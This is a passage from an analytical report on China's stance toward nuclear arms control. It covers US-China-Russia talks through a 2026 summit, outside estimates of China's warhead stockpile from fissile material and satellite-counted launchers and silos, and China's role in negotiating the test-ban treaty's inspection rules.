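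A freeze would have the opposite effect, because China's arsenal is growing fastest. If China is on course for 1,000 warheads by 2030, as the Pentagon expects, a freeze today would leave it about 380 short of that. The United States would keep an arsenal eight times as large as China's. It would give up much only if the freeze also covered deployment, because it could not then load any of the roughly 1,930 usable warheads it has in storage. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, proposes this broader freeze for all five recognised nuclear-weapon states. To check it, the other four would need China to declare how many warheads it had when the freeze began.

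A proportional cut would take more of the safety margin from the smaller force, though it sounds fairer because each side gives up the same share. With a cut of one-third, the United States would remove about eight warheads for every one that China removed, and would still have about eight for each Chinese warhead. If, as before, an attacker knows every location and has a 90% chance of destroying each target, and each Chinese warhead is a separate target, the average number of surviving Chinese warheads would fall from 62 to 41.

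Beijing therefore has a good argument against a freeze or a proportional cut, but not against every treaty. Li Bin told the Arms Control Association that China should consider joining a treaty that counted whole arsenals rather than deployed warheads, because joining would show the commitment to disarmament that China expects from the United States and Russia. Kimball suggested in 2019 that China could freeze its arsenal for as long as the United States and Russia kept reducing theirs. Beijing could have proposed either arrangement. It could not judge an American proposal, because almost a year after Trump first called for three-way talks, his administration had still not published one or said when it would.

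Wu argued that inspections copied from the US–Russian treaties would undermine a deterrent that relies on concealment, and so make Chinese cooperation impossible. The Foreign Ministry's spokespeople did not mention this difficulty in their replies, and Beijing refused before negotiations had reached it. The episode is therefore better evidence of China's attitude to unequal limits than of its attitude to inspection.

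### Who should cut first

China's demand that the largest nuclear powers disarm first predates Trump's proposal. China's 2010 defence white paper said those powers had "special and primary responsibility" for disarmament, and that drastic, verifiable and irreversible cuts by them would create the conditions for the other nuclear-weapon states to join negotiations.

The record since 2020 gives Beijing some support, because neither the United States nor Russia has made anything like a drastic cut in the weapons it could use. The American total fell by 758 warheads between January 2020 and January 2026, and the Russian total by 955, but these reductions came from dismantling weapons that the two countries had already retired. In 2019 Wu put the usable stockpiles at 3,800 American and 4,350 Russian warheads, and Kristensen and Korda now estimate 3,700 and 4,400.

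China's condition is a problem because it sets no threshold. Washington and Moscow made very large reductions after the Cold War and in 2018 finished the further cuts that New START required, yet in 2019 Geng said the precondition for three-way talks did not exist. If Beijing never says how large the cuts must be, it alone decides when the condition is met, and it can keep building until then.

Fu's version of the condition does have a threshold, but it moves as China's arsenal grows. To come down to China's level, the United States would have had to eliminate 5,480 warheads in 2020 and would have to eliminate 4,422 today. China's growth accounts for 300 of that 1,058-warhead difference. By enlarging its arsenal, China makes its terms easier to meet, but it also weakens its claim that the United States and Russia should move first.

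### New START and American motives

Fu called the three-way proposal a "hoax". He said the Trump administration was inviting China in order to create a pretext for abandoning New START, and that its real purpose was to "get rid of all the restrictions" and seek military superiority (Associated Press, 2020). He also complained about American missile defences in Asia and talk of stationing medium-range missiles there.

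Many Americans also suspected that Washington was bringing up China to avoid extending New START. Countryman called the demand for a broader treaty a deliberate "poison pill", because nobody could negotiate one before New START expired. Alexandra Bell of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told CNN that avoiding an extension was the only reason to bring up China. A Russian official, Vladimir Leontyev, said Washington had rejected a meeting of lawyers to work out how to extend the treaty. American officials said they were still considering whether an extension would help or hinder their effort to bring China in, and that they could complete one quickly by exchanging diplomatic notes.

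Two later events bear on the charge. After Trump left office, Washington and Moscow extended New START for five years without China. This removed the supposed pretext, but Beijing became no more willing to join three-way talks. In 2026, with Trump back in office, the treaty lapsed. Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. Kimball wrote in December that negotiations had not begun with either Russia or China.

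Beijing had good reason to doubt Washington's intentions, but those doubts do not explain its refusal, since China could have attended the Vienna talks, listened to the proposal and rejected it. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 2019 that by turning the Americans down quietly, China had lost a chance to lead on arms control and to explain its comparatively restrained nuclear policies publicly. China may have stayed away partly because the Americans would have asked for numbers on the first day.

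### One meeting in 2023

China did discuss nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023. The two governments met without Russia and did not negotiate limits on either side's forces. The American arsenal was still many times larger than China's, so Beijing evidently regards inequality as a bar to negotiating limits but not to talking.

In July 2024, before a second meeting had taken place, China announced that it was discontinuing the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It did not cite its objections from 2019 and 2020, and the arms sales affect neither the ratio of warheads nor how easily Chinese missiles can be found. Beijing was using the talks to register a political complaint. The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s had also depended on good relations, and ended when relations worsened.

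Washington also broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But the United States and Russia still had a treaty in force, and its obligations continued, at least formally, after the talks stopped. The US–China consultation depended only on both governments' willingness to keep meeting.

### Trump's second attempt

Trump raised the subject again when he visited Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home, he told reporters that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi Jinping and received "a very positive response", although nobody had committed to anything. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). In April, an American official had said that Washington had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk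 reduction and nuclear testing, but diplomats could not confirm that any written proposal existed.

Taiwan came up on the same trip. Trump said he was holding back an arms package for the island worth at least $12 billion and called it "a very good negotiating chip". He did not say he would trade it for nuclear talks, but China had ended the previous talks over US arms sales to Taiwan.

After Xi visited Washington on 24 September, the White House said Trump had argued for three-way arms control negotiations, while the Chinese account again left the subject out, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026). Lower-ranking officials were talking more than their leaders' statements suggested. The State Department said it had been quietly discussing force levels and nuclear testing with China on the sidelines of five-power meetings.

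Beijing answered publicly on 16 October, after Trump said he was consulting China and Russia about denuclearisation. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that the United States should first meet its special responsibility to disarm, and that China's nuclear forces were on an entirely different scale from those of the United States and Russia. She called it unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage, as Meng (2026) reported in Chinese in *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*. Mao gave almost the same reasons as Geng had in 2019, although the ratio between the American and Chinese arsenals had more than halved.

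### The Shenzhen summit

Five weeks later, on 19 November 2026, Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen for the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. It lasted 80 minutes. Nuclear weapons were on the agenda, apparently because Trump insisted.

The nuclear part of their joint declaration is two sentences long. The three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The opening paragraph adds a general commitment to strategic stability, and the other three points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court.

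The presidents did not agree to limit, freeze or reduce any weapons. The text published by Xinhua does not mention data exchange, inspection, nuclear testing, missile defence or no first use. It also gives no start date for the dialogue and does not identify the officials who will conduct it. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

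Very little of this was new. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and all five recognised nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022. The five also said then that they wished to create conditions for disarmament, which the Shenzhen text omits. Wu had recommended in 2019 that the three countries issue this sentence together, but only after acknowledging that each was vulnerable to the others. The presidents adopted the sentence but left out the acknowledgement, the part Chinese strategists care about most.

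The dialogue is still a change in form, because China has agreed to three-way talks with the United States and Russia after refusing them for seven years. But China avoided the term "arms control", and talks about risks may not lead to talks about numbers of weapons.

Xi's remarks were milder than his Foreign Ministry's had been in October. He said that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time" and called for mechanisms to prevent crises and communicate during them, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). His published remarks did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted this. The omission may mean that Beijing is preparing to relax the condition,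 or equally that Xi, as host, did not want to lecture his guests. One speech is weak evidence that China has changed a position it has held since at least 2010.

Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would reduce his own by 2,000. His account may be unreliable, since he also said in 2019 that China wanted to join a three-way treaty. If it is accurate, Beijing has moved far from Fu's terms, which would now require the United States to give up 4,422 warheads, more than twice the 2,000 Trump described.

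How much Washington would give up depends on whether retired warheads count towards the 2,000. If they do, it could take 1,342 from the dismantlement queue and lose only 658 usable ones, which would leave it with about five times as many warheads as China. If all 2,000 had to come from the usable stockpile, it would keep 1,700, less than three times as many as China. Trump said that a deep reduction would be "a hard thing" for him.

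## Estimating China's arsenal without declarations

Analysts base outside estimates, such as the figure of 620 Chinese warheads in these comparisons, on three kinds of evidence. They estimate how much plutonium and enriched uranium China has made, which limits how many warheads it could have. They count missiles, submarines and bombers in satellite images and parade footage, and assume a number of warheads for each. They also use figures the US government publishes from its own intelligence, though they usually can't check these figures.

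### A ceiling from plutonium and uranium

The two-stage thermonuclear warheads on long-range missiles contain a few kilograms of plutonium as well as enriched uranium. China made its weapons plutonium in two reactors, at Jiuquan in Gansu province and Guangyuan in Sichuan, and appears to have shut both by the end of 1986. China never published the reactors' output. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017) reconstructs it from official histories, former employees' recollections and satellite images.

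A reactor's plutonium output follows from the heat it generates. Zhang's totals imply that these two made roughly 0.9 grams for each megawatt of heat they sustained for a day. Zhang put the design power of each at 600 megawatts and assumed that in most years it ran 80% of the time, so one reactor made:

600 MW × 292 days × 0.9 g = about 158 kg of plutonium a year

The evidence for the design power is indirect. The cooling towers at Jiuquan look large enough for a reactor of up to 840 megawatts. According to Chinese sources, engineers raised the two reactors' output by 20% and 30% in the late 1970s and called the result "2.5 reactors". That description makes sense only if both reactors had started at the same power.

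Zhang added up each year's production and estimated that Jiuquan made 2 tonnes of plutonium and Guangyuan made 1.4 tonnes. Not all of that is available for warheads. The reactors also made tritium, a form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear weapons, which reduced their plutonium output by perhaps 180 kg. China probably lost about 160 kg in processing and used about 200 kg in nuclear tests.

3.4 − 0.18 − 0.16 − 0.20 = about 2.9 tonnes

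Zhang puts the error at 0.6 tonnes either way, mostly because nobody outside China knows how quickly the reactors wound down in the 1980s. Zhang assumed that they ran at half their 1979 rate. Assuming a quarter or three-quarters instead moves the total by 560 kg. The latest figure from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), is still about 3 tonnes.

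The next step is to divide by the amount of plutonium in one warhead, which China has not disclosed either. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a specialist blog, used 3 to 5 kg, and the Union of Concerned Scientists used 4 kg in *New Estimates of Chinese Pu and HEU Production*.

| Plutonium stock | Warheads at 3 kg each | At 4 kg | At 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 tonnes | 767 | 575 | 460 |
| 2.9 tonnes | 967 | 725 | 580 |
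| 3.5 tonnes | 1,167 | 875 | 700 |

The central estimate is 725 warheads, with a plausible range of 460 to almost 1,170. An estimate based on enriched uranium gives a similar range. Zhang estimates that China has 14 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, give or take 3, which is enough for 440 to 1,130 warheads at 15 to 25 kg each.

These numbers are ceilings, since nuclear-armed states keep some material in reserve. They are still useful for checking other claims. If China has 620 warheads and has made no new plutonium for them, three of the nine combinations in the table are impossible. At 4 kg each, those warheads would have used about 2.5 of the 2.9 tonnes, leaving enough for roughly 100 more. Only one combination allows more than 1,000 warheads, the number the Pentagon expects by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues think the existing stock could be enough for about 1,000, while the Pentagon wrote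 in 2024 that China "probably will need to begin producing new plutonium this decade".

The stated error range is probably too narrow. In 2010 the panel estimated 1.8 tonnes, plus or minus 0.5. Zhang's later range starts at 2.3 tonnes, the top of the earlier range, because new Chinese sources had changed the assumed history of the reactors. *China's Historical Plutonium Production* (Swegle and Yeaw, 2022) compared Zhang's estimate with a Russian one from 2013 and found that the two differed widely in both methods and results.

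The ceiling may also rise soon. China is building two fast-breeder reactors in Fujian province, and satellite images suggest that the first may already be running. China says they are civilian. *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, estimates that each could make 130 to 165 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 33 to 41 warheads at 4 kg each. China stopped reporting its civil plutonium after 2016, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had diverted any to weapons.

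### Counting launchers

To estimate how many warheads China actually has, analysts turn to the missiles, submarines and aircraft that would carry them. Kristensen and colleagues set out their count in a table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), which reduces to this:

| Weapon | Launchers | Assumption | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 intermediate-range missile | 300 | One-third have a nuclear mission | 100 |
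| DF-5 missile in older-style silos | 23 | Twelve carry five warheads, the rest one | 71 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG on trucks | 104 | One each | 104 |
| DF-41 on trucks | 28 | Three each | 84 |
| DF-31B in the three new silo fields | 320 | China has made about half the warheads | 150 |
| JL-3 on six submarines | 72 | One each | 72 |
| H-6N bomber | 20 | One each | 20 |
| Warheads for weapons not yet in service | | | 19 |
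| Total | 867 | | 620 |

The launcher column has stronger evidence behind it. China builds its missile bases to standard layouts, so analysts can estimate the number of trucks by counting garages, which is how they arrive at 28 DF-41s. On 8 March 2026, satellite images showed all six missile submarines in port, four at Hainan and two at a northern shipyard. Some launcher figures come from sources other than imagery. The count of 300 DF-26 launchers matches a Pentagon figure that may include launchers for unfinished bases.

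The assumptions about warheads are much less certain, and small changes in them can change the total substantially. Assuming that every DF-26 has a nuclear mission would add 200 warheads to the estimate, while assuming that each DF-41 carries only one warhead would remove 56. In 2023 the commander of US nuclear forces, General Anthony Cotton, suggested that the DF-31A could carry several warheads, although US Air Force intelligence had credited it with one. Assuming two on each DF-31A and DF-31AG would add 104. Satellites could not detect any of these differences.

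The 150 warheads that Kristensen and colleagues assign to the new silos are the part of their count that depends most on the Pentagon's estimate. They explain that they can reach the Pentagon's total of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the silos. They conclude that China must have produced many warheads for missiles it has not finished deploying. That is reasonable if the Pentagon is right, but it means that their total does not confirm the Pentagon's. Without the silo warheads, their count would be 470.

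### The claim of 3,000 warheads

Combining these methods can expose a bad estimate. A Georgetown University team collected a large amount of material from the internet about China's military tunnels and inferred a hidden arsenal of as many as 3,000 warheads. In *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen showed that the estimate was wrong by checking it against the fissile material, the missiles and the satellite images.

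Kristensen calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would need 9 to 12 tonnes of plutonium, but the best estimate of China's stock at the time was 1.8 tonnes. Even the later estimate of 2.9 tonnes would be too little, since it would leave less than a kilogram for each warhead.

The team had also counted missiles that do not carry nuclear warheads, including short-range ones. It had identified a valley near Kunming as a base for DF-31 missiles, apparently based on a post in a Chinese web forum. When Kristensen laid an image of a DF-31 launcher over the satellite picture, the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for the launcher. The site looked more like a munitions depot. Kristensen himself estimated that China had about 240 warheads.

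The length of the tunnels was poor evidence of the number of warheads, because tunnels can hold almost anything. But the methods that disproved the claim gave little warning of the buildup that followed. Kristensen, citing a 2009 US intelligence judgement, wrote that no vast expansion was in sight. He thought China probably made only enough tritium to maintain about 300 weapons. China now has twice that many, if current estimates are right.

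### Three silo fields in the desert

Satellite images proved far more informative in 2021, when researchers disclosed three fields of missile silos within about six weeks. Decker Eveleth, an incoming student at the Middlebury Institute in California, found the first near Yumen, in Gansu province. Lewis and Eveleth explain in *Chinese ICBM Silos* (2021) that nobody could have searched the desert with high-resolution satellite images, because each covers only about 80 square kilometres. Eveleth instead used coarser images from the company Planet, which photographs huge areas almost daily at about 3 metres per pixel. The search took weeks, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021).

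Large shelters about 3 km apart suggested that China was building missile silos at Yumen. Analysts had already seen identical shelters at Jilantai, a missile training area, where parts of a silo lay in the open beside them. A few images of Yumen showed round pits before the shelters went up. Trenches, probably for cables, connected groups of ten sites to what looked like launch control centres. Lewis and Eveleth counted 120 silos under construction. They first dated the start of construction to after February 2021, but corrected this when older images showed work from March 2020.

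On 26 July the Federation of American Scientists announced another silo field, which Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen had found near Hami in Xinjiang. Work there had begun only that February, so Kristensen and Korda (2021) were partly projecting when they wrote that it might eventually include 110 silos. ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, examined the field with radar satellites, detected construction at 75 of the 110 sites, and assumed the other 35 were finished.

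The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute disclosed the last field on 12 August. Lee's *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site* compared free images taken by the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites between May and August. The site is near Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, and no known missile unit was based nearby. Lee identified it because its spacing, excavation and shelters resembled those of the other fields. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reported that at least 29 silos were then under construction. The field, now usually called Yulin, has 90 silos.

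That makes 320 in all. Some sceptics suggested the sites were for wind turbines, but US officials appeared to confirm that they were silos. China's Foreign Ministry told the Associated Press that it was unaware of the situation at Hami.

The sites were easier to identify than the weapons meant for them. Lewis and Eveleth thought the silos were probably for the DF-41, but the Pentagon now says the missiles in them are from the older DF-31 family. *New Silo Type Built at 1st Test and Training District in Jilantai*, a China Aerospace Studies Institute paper, suggests that a launch structure China has since built there may be for shorter-range missiles, because it appears shallower than a silo for intercontinental ones.

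### How many silos hold missiles

In 2021 Lewis leaned strongly towards thinking that China was building more silos than missiles, so that an attacker would not know which silos to hit. Eveleth was neutral. An American plan from the late 1970s to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters was a precedent, and China itself had dug shallow decoy silos for its DF-5s.

The Pentagon reported in 2024 that China had loaded some missiles into the silos, and on 23 December 2025 that it had "likely loaded more than 100", enough to fill about a third of them. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies but found no sign of widespread loading at any of the fields. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, suggests that the Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted communications.

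The two findings are compatible. Loading a missile takes much less time than building a silo, so commercial satellites can miss it. In April and May 2024, for instance, the Federation's analysts saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for loading work, and the analysts linked them to US intelligence reports that corruption had left China with silo lids that did not open properly. They could not tell whether crews had covered the remaining silos on days without usable images.

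A silo that holds a missile may still contain no warhead, since China normally stores its warheads separately. Underground complexes at Yumen and Hami might hold warheads, but the images show only the tunnel entrances. Counting launchers can also be misleading, since the Pentagon estimates that China has 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles.

### Estimates and forecasts since 2020

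The Pentagon publishes its figures in an annual report to Congress. It rarely gives evidence for them, because doing so could reveal how it obtained the information. The outside estimates in the table come from SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists. SIPRI's are for January of each year, while the Pentagon's recent reports have tended to appear late in the year.

| Year | Pentagon's stockpile estimate | Pentagon's longest forecast | Outside estimates |
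|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | | 320 (SIPRI); 290 (Federation, end of 2019) |
| 2021 | | Up to 1,000 by 2030 | 350 (SIPRI) |
| 2022 | Over 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 | |
| 2023 | Over 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | About 400 (SIPRI) |
| 2024 | Over 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | About 500 (SIPRI) |
| 2025 | Low 600s | Over 1,000 by 2030 | 600 (both) |
| 2026 | | | 620 (both) |

Dawn's *China posts fastest growth in nuclear arsenal to 600 warheads* (2025) reports SIPRI's statement that China's stockpile had grown by roughly 100 warheads a year since 2023. SIPRI's figures for 2023 and 2024 follow from that statement.

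In 2020 the Pentagon's estimate was the lowest of the three. Kristensen called it "one of the most surprising bits" of that year's report, according to Exchange Monitor. By 2023 the Pentagon's estimate was higher than the others, though part of the gap reflects the estimates' different dates. Chinese officials dismiss the Pentagon's reports as exaggerated, but a department trying to inflate the threat would be unlikely to have started with the lowest estimate.

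All three figures now fall between 600 and roughly 620, but they are not fully independent. SIPRI notes that its tables summarise work that the same authors publish through the Federation, and Breaking Defense (2025) identifies Kristensen as a researcher at both. SIPRI and the Federation therefore supply a single estimate, which relies on the Pentagon's for the warheads in the new silos. Kristensen and colleagues warn that analysts who build on one another's numbers can create an echo chamber.

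Forecasts have a worse record than estimates. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China would have 818 warheads by 1994, which was far too many. In 1999 it predicted more than 460 by 2020, over twice what the Pentagon reported in 2020. A later forecast underestimated the pace of growth. In May 2019 the agency's director said that China would probably at least double its stockpile over the next decade, but by the Pentagon's figures, China had done so by 2022.

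The Pentagon forecasts that China will have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues think it arrived at this forecast by extending the growth rate of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. China's production has since slowed, which the Pentagon acknowledged while keeping its forecast. To go from 620 warheads in January 2026 to 1,000, China would have to add 95 a year to get there by the start of 2030, or 76 a year by the end. SIPRI's estimate rose by 20 during 2025. The Pentagon has not repeated its forecast of 1,500 warheads since 2022.

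The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, argues that the Federation and others have considerably understated China's progress in warhead design. This matters for the count because smaller warheads would let China put more than one on missiles that analysts assume carry only one.

### Planning against an unknown number

Remote methods have established where China's silos are and when it started digging them, and they give a fairly good count of launchers. They reveal much less about what the launchers contain. Kristensen and colleagues have more confidence in their figures for China than in those for India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, but less than in those for the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states.

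American planners need the information that is hardest to get. When reminded that China's stockpile was far smaller than America's, Lieutenant General Thomas Bussiere, then deputy commander of US Strategic Command, replied that what counted was "what is operationally fielded" and the posture of those forces. Satellites cannot establish either with confidence. US strategy has traditionally aimed to hold an enemy's nuclear forces at risk, so a silo that might contain a missile is a potential target even if it is empty. This is one reason China may prefer to keep secret which silos are loaded.

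Kristensen pointed out in 2021 that the silos also lie beyond the reach of conventional cruise missiles fired from ships in the Pacific. He expected them to become targets for nuclear missiles, mainly the Tridents on American submarines, according to WTOP's *China appears to be expanding its nuclear capabilities, new report says* (2021). Unless the United States deploys more Trident warheads, each one reserved for an empty silo leaves one fewer for other targets. However, planners do not have to cover all 320 silos at once.

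On 12 August 2021, the day Lee's findings appeared, Admiral Charles Richard of US Strategic Command called China's expansion a "strategic breakout", though most of the silos were still under construction. His successor, Cotton, said in March 2025 that China had more intercontinental missile launchers than the United States and would probably at least triple its stockpile by 2035, according to Schneider (2026) in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*. The launcher comparison includes silos that may be empty. Tripling the roughly 600 warheads China had in early 2025 would give about 1,800, more than any of the Pentagon's annual reports since 2020 has forecast.

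Forecasts matter so much because the United States needs years to build new weapons and has to decide on them before it knows how many silos China will fill. Buying enough for 1,500 Chinese warheads would be wasteful if China stopped at 700, and the extra American weapons might lead Beijing to keep building. But planning for only 700 would leave the United States with too few weapons if China continued past that number.

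An analyst quoted by Asia Times proposes avoiding the dilemma by giving up on destroying most of China's missiles before launch. The United States would accept mutual vulnerability and keep the ability to build more warheads later as insurance. This approach depends less on knowing what is in the silos, because China also has missiles on trucks. Kristensen and colleagues think even a large nuclear power could not destroy all of those, because they are dispersed among tunnels across vast mountainous areas.

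## The nuclear test ban and inspection of test sites

Outsiders can check a ban on nuclear testing from a distance much better than they could check a limit on warheads, because seismometers can detect a large underground explosion thousands of kilometres away, while satellites cannot see what is inside a silo. They would still need inspectors to investigate small or ambiguous events. China has negotiated detailed inspection rules for a nuclear weapons treaty only once, in the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT).

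The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, military or civilian. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated it in Geneva from January 1994 to the summer of 1996, and China was among the first to sign it that September. It has never entered into force, because 44 listed countries must all ratify it first. China, the United States and six others have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. No country can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

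### Inspection as a last resort

*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) reconstructs the talks from notes made at the time and later interviews with negotiators, including the Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, and the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar. China feared that inspectors would spy and interfere in its sovereign affairs. It wanted inspections to be rare, and to happen only after compulsory consultations had failed to explain a suspicious event. India, Pakistan and Israel took a similar position. Israel sided with Washington on most other questions, but it too feared that inspections would be abused, because hostile neighbours could demand access to its nuclear facility at Dimona.

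The United States wanted inspectors to arrive quickly, before evidence disappeared. Aftershocks fade, radioactive xenon decays, and a cheating government can remove debris. Underground rubble, cavities and some radioactivity last much longer, but inspectors may have to drill to find them.

China proposed up to three days of consultations after an inspection request, then up to three weeks to consider the request and prepare. If a country requested an inspection on the day of an explosion, inspectors might arrive 24 days later. Xenon-133, one of the gases they would look for, loses half its radioactivity every 5.2 days, so only about 4% would be left. Under the final treaty, inspectors would enter the country within six days, when about 45% would remain. Pakistan disputed the value of this speed, arguing that a well-hidden test would release almost no gas and cause almost no aftershocks.

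China was more open to monitoring when it could choose the occasion. It wanted the treaty to permit nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as mining, which other governments suspected would be cover for weapons tests. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), Sha offered international on-site monitoring of "the whole process". China would have decided when and where to hold these explosions, whereas a rival would choose the time and place of a challenge inspection. China eventually accepted a ban on civilian explosions that countries can lift only by two unanimous decisions.

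### Whose evidence counts

The treaty set up the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactivity. Every member receives the data. China wanted this network to be the only source of evidence that could justify an inspection. The United States wanted to use its national technical means as well, and Ledogar described this as a condition of American participation.

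American officials often cited Iraq, whose advanced nuclear weapons programme international inspectors had missed before 1991. They also argued that a government planning to cheat could study a published monitoring network and design an explosion too small for it to detect. The government could not plan around American satellites and sensors in this way, they said, because it would not know exactly what they could detect.

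China replied that national technical means were "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective" and available to only a few countries. It said it had already suffered from false American intelligence. China and Pakistan wanted the international network to have its own satellites, and sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. That would have given all members some of the information that only the richest could collect. The treaty commits its members to examine these technologies but does not include them in the network.

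Several governments looked for a compromise. France suggested allowing both kinds of evidence but giving them different weight, and South Africa wanted the new test-ban organisation to evaluate what governments submitted. The United States rejected these ideas because it expected the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Senate to oppose a treaty that restricted American evidence.

Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, settled the matter largely in Washington's favour. The final text lets a country base an inspection request on network data, national technical means or both, provided it obtained the information in line with international law. Russia understood this condition to exclude espionage. Ramaker also put on record that verification would respect sovereignty and rely on objective information. China accepted the result and concentrated on making inspections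 harder to approve.

### Thirty votes out of 51

A 51-member Executive Council would decide on inspections. Negotiators compared "red light" rules, under which an inspection would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it, with "green light" rules, under which the council would first have to approve it. The United States preferred a red light rule, while China wanted a green light rule requiring a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes.

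In May 1996 Ramaker proposed a "green light" rule, under which an inspection would need the approval of a simple majority, or 26 votes. The Americans disliked the rule but said they could accept it. Sha refused, pointing out that the draft elsewhere required a two-thirds majority for matters of substance, and arguing that sending inspectors into a country was clearly such a matter. When Ramaker kept the simple majority in his June text, which he meant to be final, Sha said China could not sign.

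Sha confirmed that Britain, France and Russia would accept a three-fifths majority, then offered it. The United States held out until August, when it agreed to "at least 30 affirmative votes", which is just under three-fifths and halfway between 26 and 34. This was the only substantive change to Ramaker's June text.

Because the treaty requires a fixed number of yes votes, an abstention has the same effect as a no. A simple majority rule would have let 26 members block an inspection by withholding their support. The final rule lets 22 members do so, and China's original proposal would have let 18.

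China was afraid that the United States and its allies would outvote it, and it was prepared to stay out of the treaty over the four-vote difference between a simple majority and the final rule. North America and Western Europe have ten seats on the council and Eastern Europe has seven. Even if all 17 members voted for an inspection, including Russia if it held a seat, the United States would need 13 more votes under the final rule, compared with nine under a simple majority.

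| Issue | China's position | US position | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a request | Network data only | Any relevant information, including national technical means | Network data, lawfully obtained national technical means, or both |
| Consultation first | Compulsory, for up to three days | Optional | Encouraged; the accused state has 72 hours to explain itself |
| Starting an inspection | 34 yes votes | Automatic unless a majority objects | 30 yes votes |
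| Time before arrival | Up to three weeks after consultations | As short as possible | Six days from the request |
| Length | 15 days, then up to 30 more after another two-thirds vote | Two phases, the second more intrusive | 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 |

China therefore did much better on the vote than on the evidence, speed or length of inspections. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Chinese account by Zou Yunhua published by Stanford's CISAC research centre in 1998, says China was not entirely satisfied with the text but thought it the best result available. Zou also gives other reasons for signing, including China's wish for a peaceful environment in which to develop its economy.

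### How an inspection would run

If the treaty were in force and the United States suspected China of testing, it would send an inspection request with its evidence to the council and the organisation's director-general. The director-general would inform China within six hours and ask for an explanation. China would have 72 hours to reply, and the council would have to vote within 96 hours of the request. Both countries could speak in the debate, but neither could vote.

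If the council approved, the inspectors would reach China within six days of the request, and China might have only 24 hours' notice. They could search a single continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, starting with the least intrusive methods, such as looking at the site from the ground and the air. They could then measure aftershocks, sample gases and survey the ground. Drilling into a suspected explosion site would require a separate majority vote.

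The inspectors would report on their progress within 25 days. Their work would then continue unless a majority of the council voted to stop it. The treaty therefore switches to the red-light rule that Washington wanted from the start once an inspection has begun. With an extension, the inspectors could stay for 130 days, nearly three times the 45 that China had proposed.

The treaty also protects the inspected country through *managed access*, which lets it shield unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. China could keep inspectors out of a sensitive building, but would then have to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it had not tested there. It could also refuse to let an American observer accompany the team, though the inspectors would record the refusal. The inspectors would report facts but not decide whether China had broken the treaty. If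 the council judged the request frivolous or abusive, it could penalise the United States, for example by making it pay the costs.

On paper, the test ban's on-site inspections are the most intrusive nuclear inspections China has ever accepted. A rival could choose the site, use its own satellite data as evidence and have inspectors in China within a week. The limits on what inspectors could learn help explain why China agreed. They would be looking for signs of an explosion and would have no right to count warheads or look for missiles. Every member has the same obligations regardless of the size of its arsenal, and the inspectors would work for an international organisation.

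China has never had to keep this promise, because the treaty has not taken effect. According to CISAC, China's other firm demand late in the talks was that every country able to test must join first. Those countries included India, which refused to sign and still has not. By insisting on this condition, China helped ensure that inspections would not start soon, if at all.

### Monitoring stations since 1996

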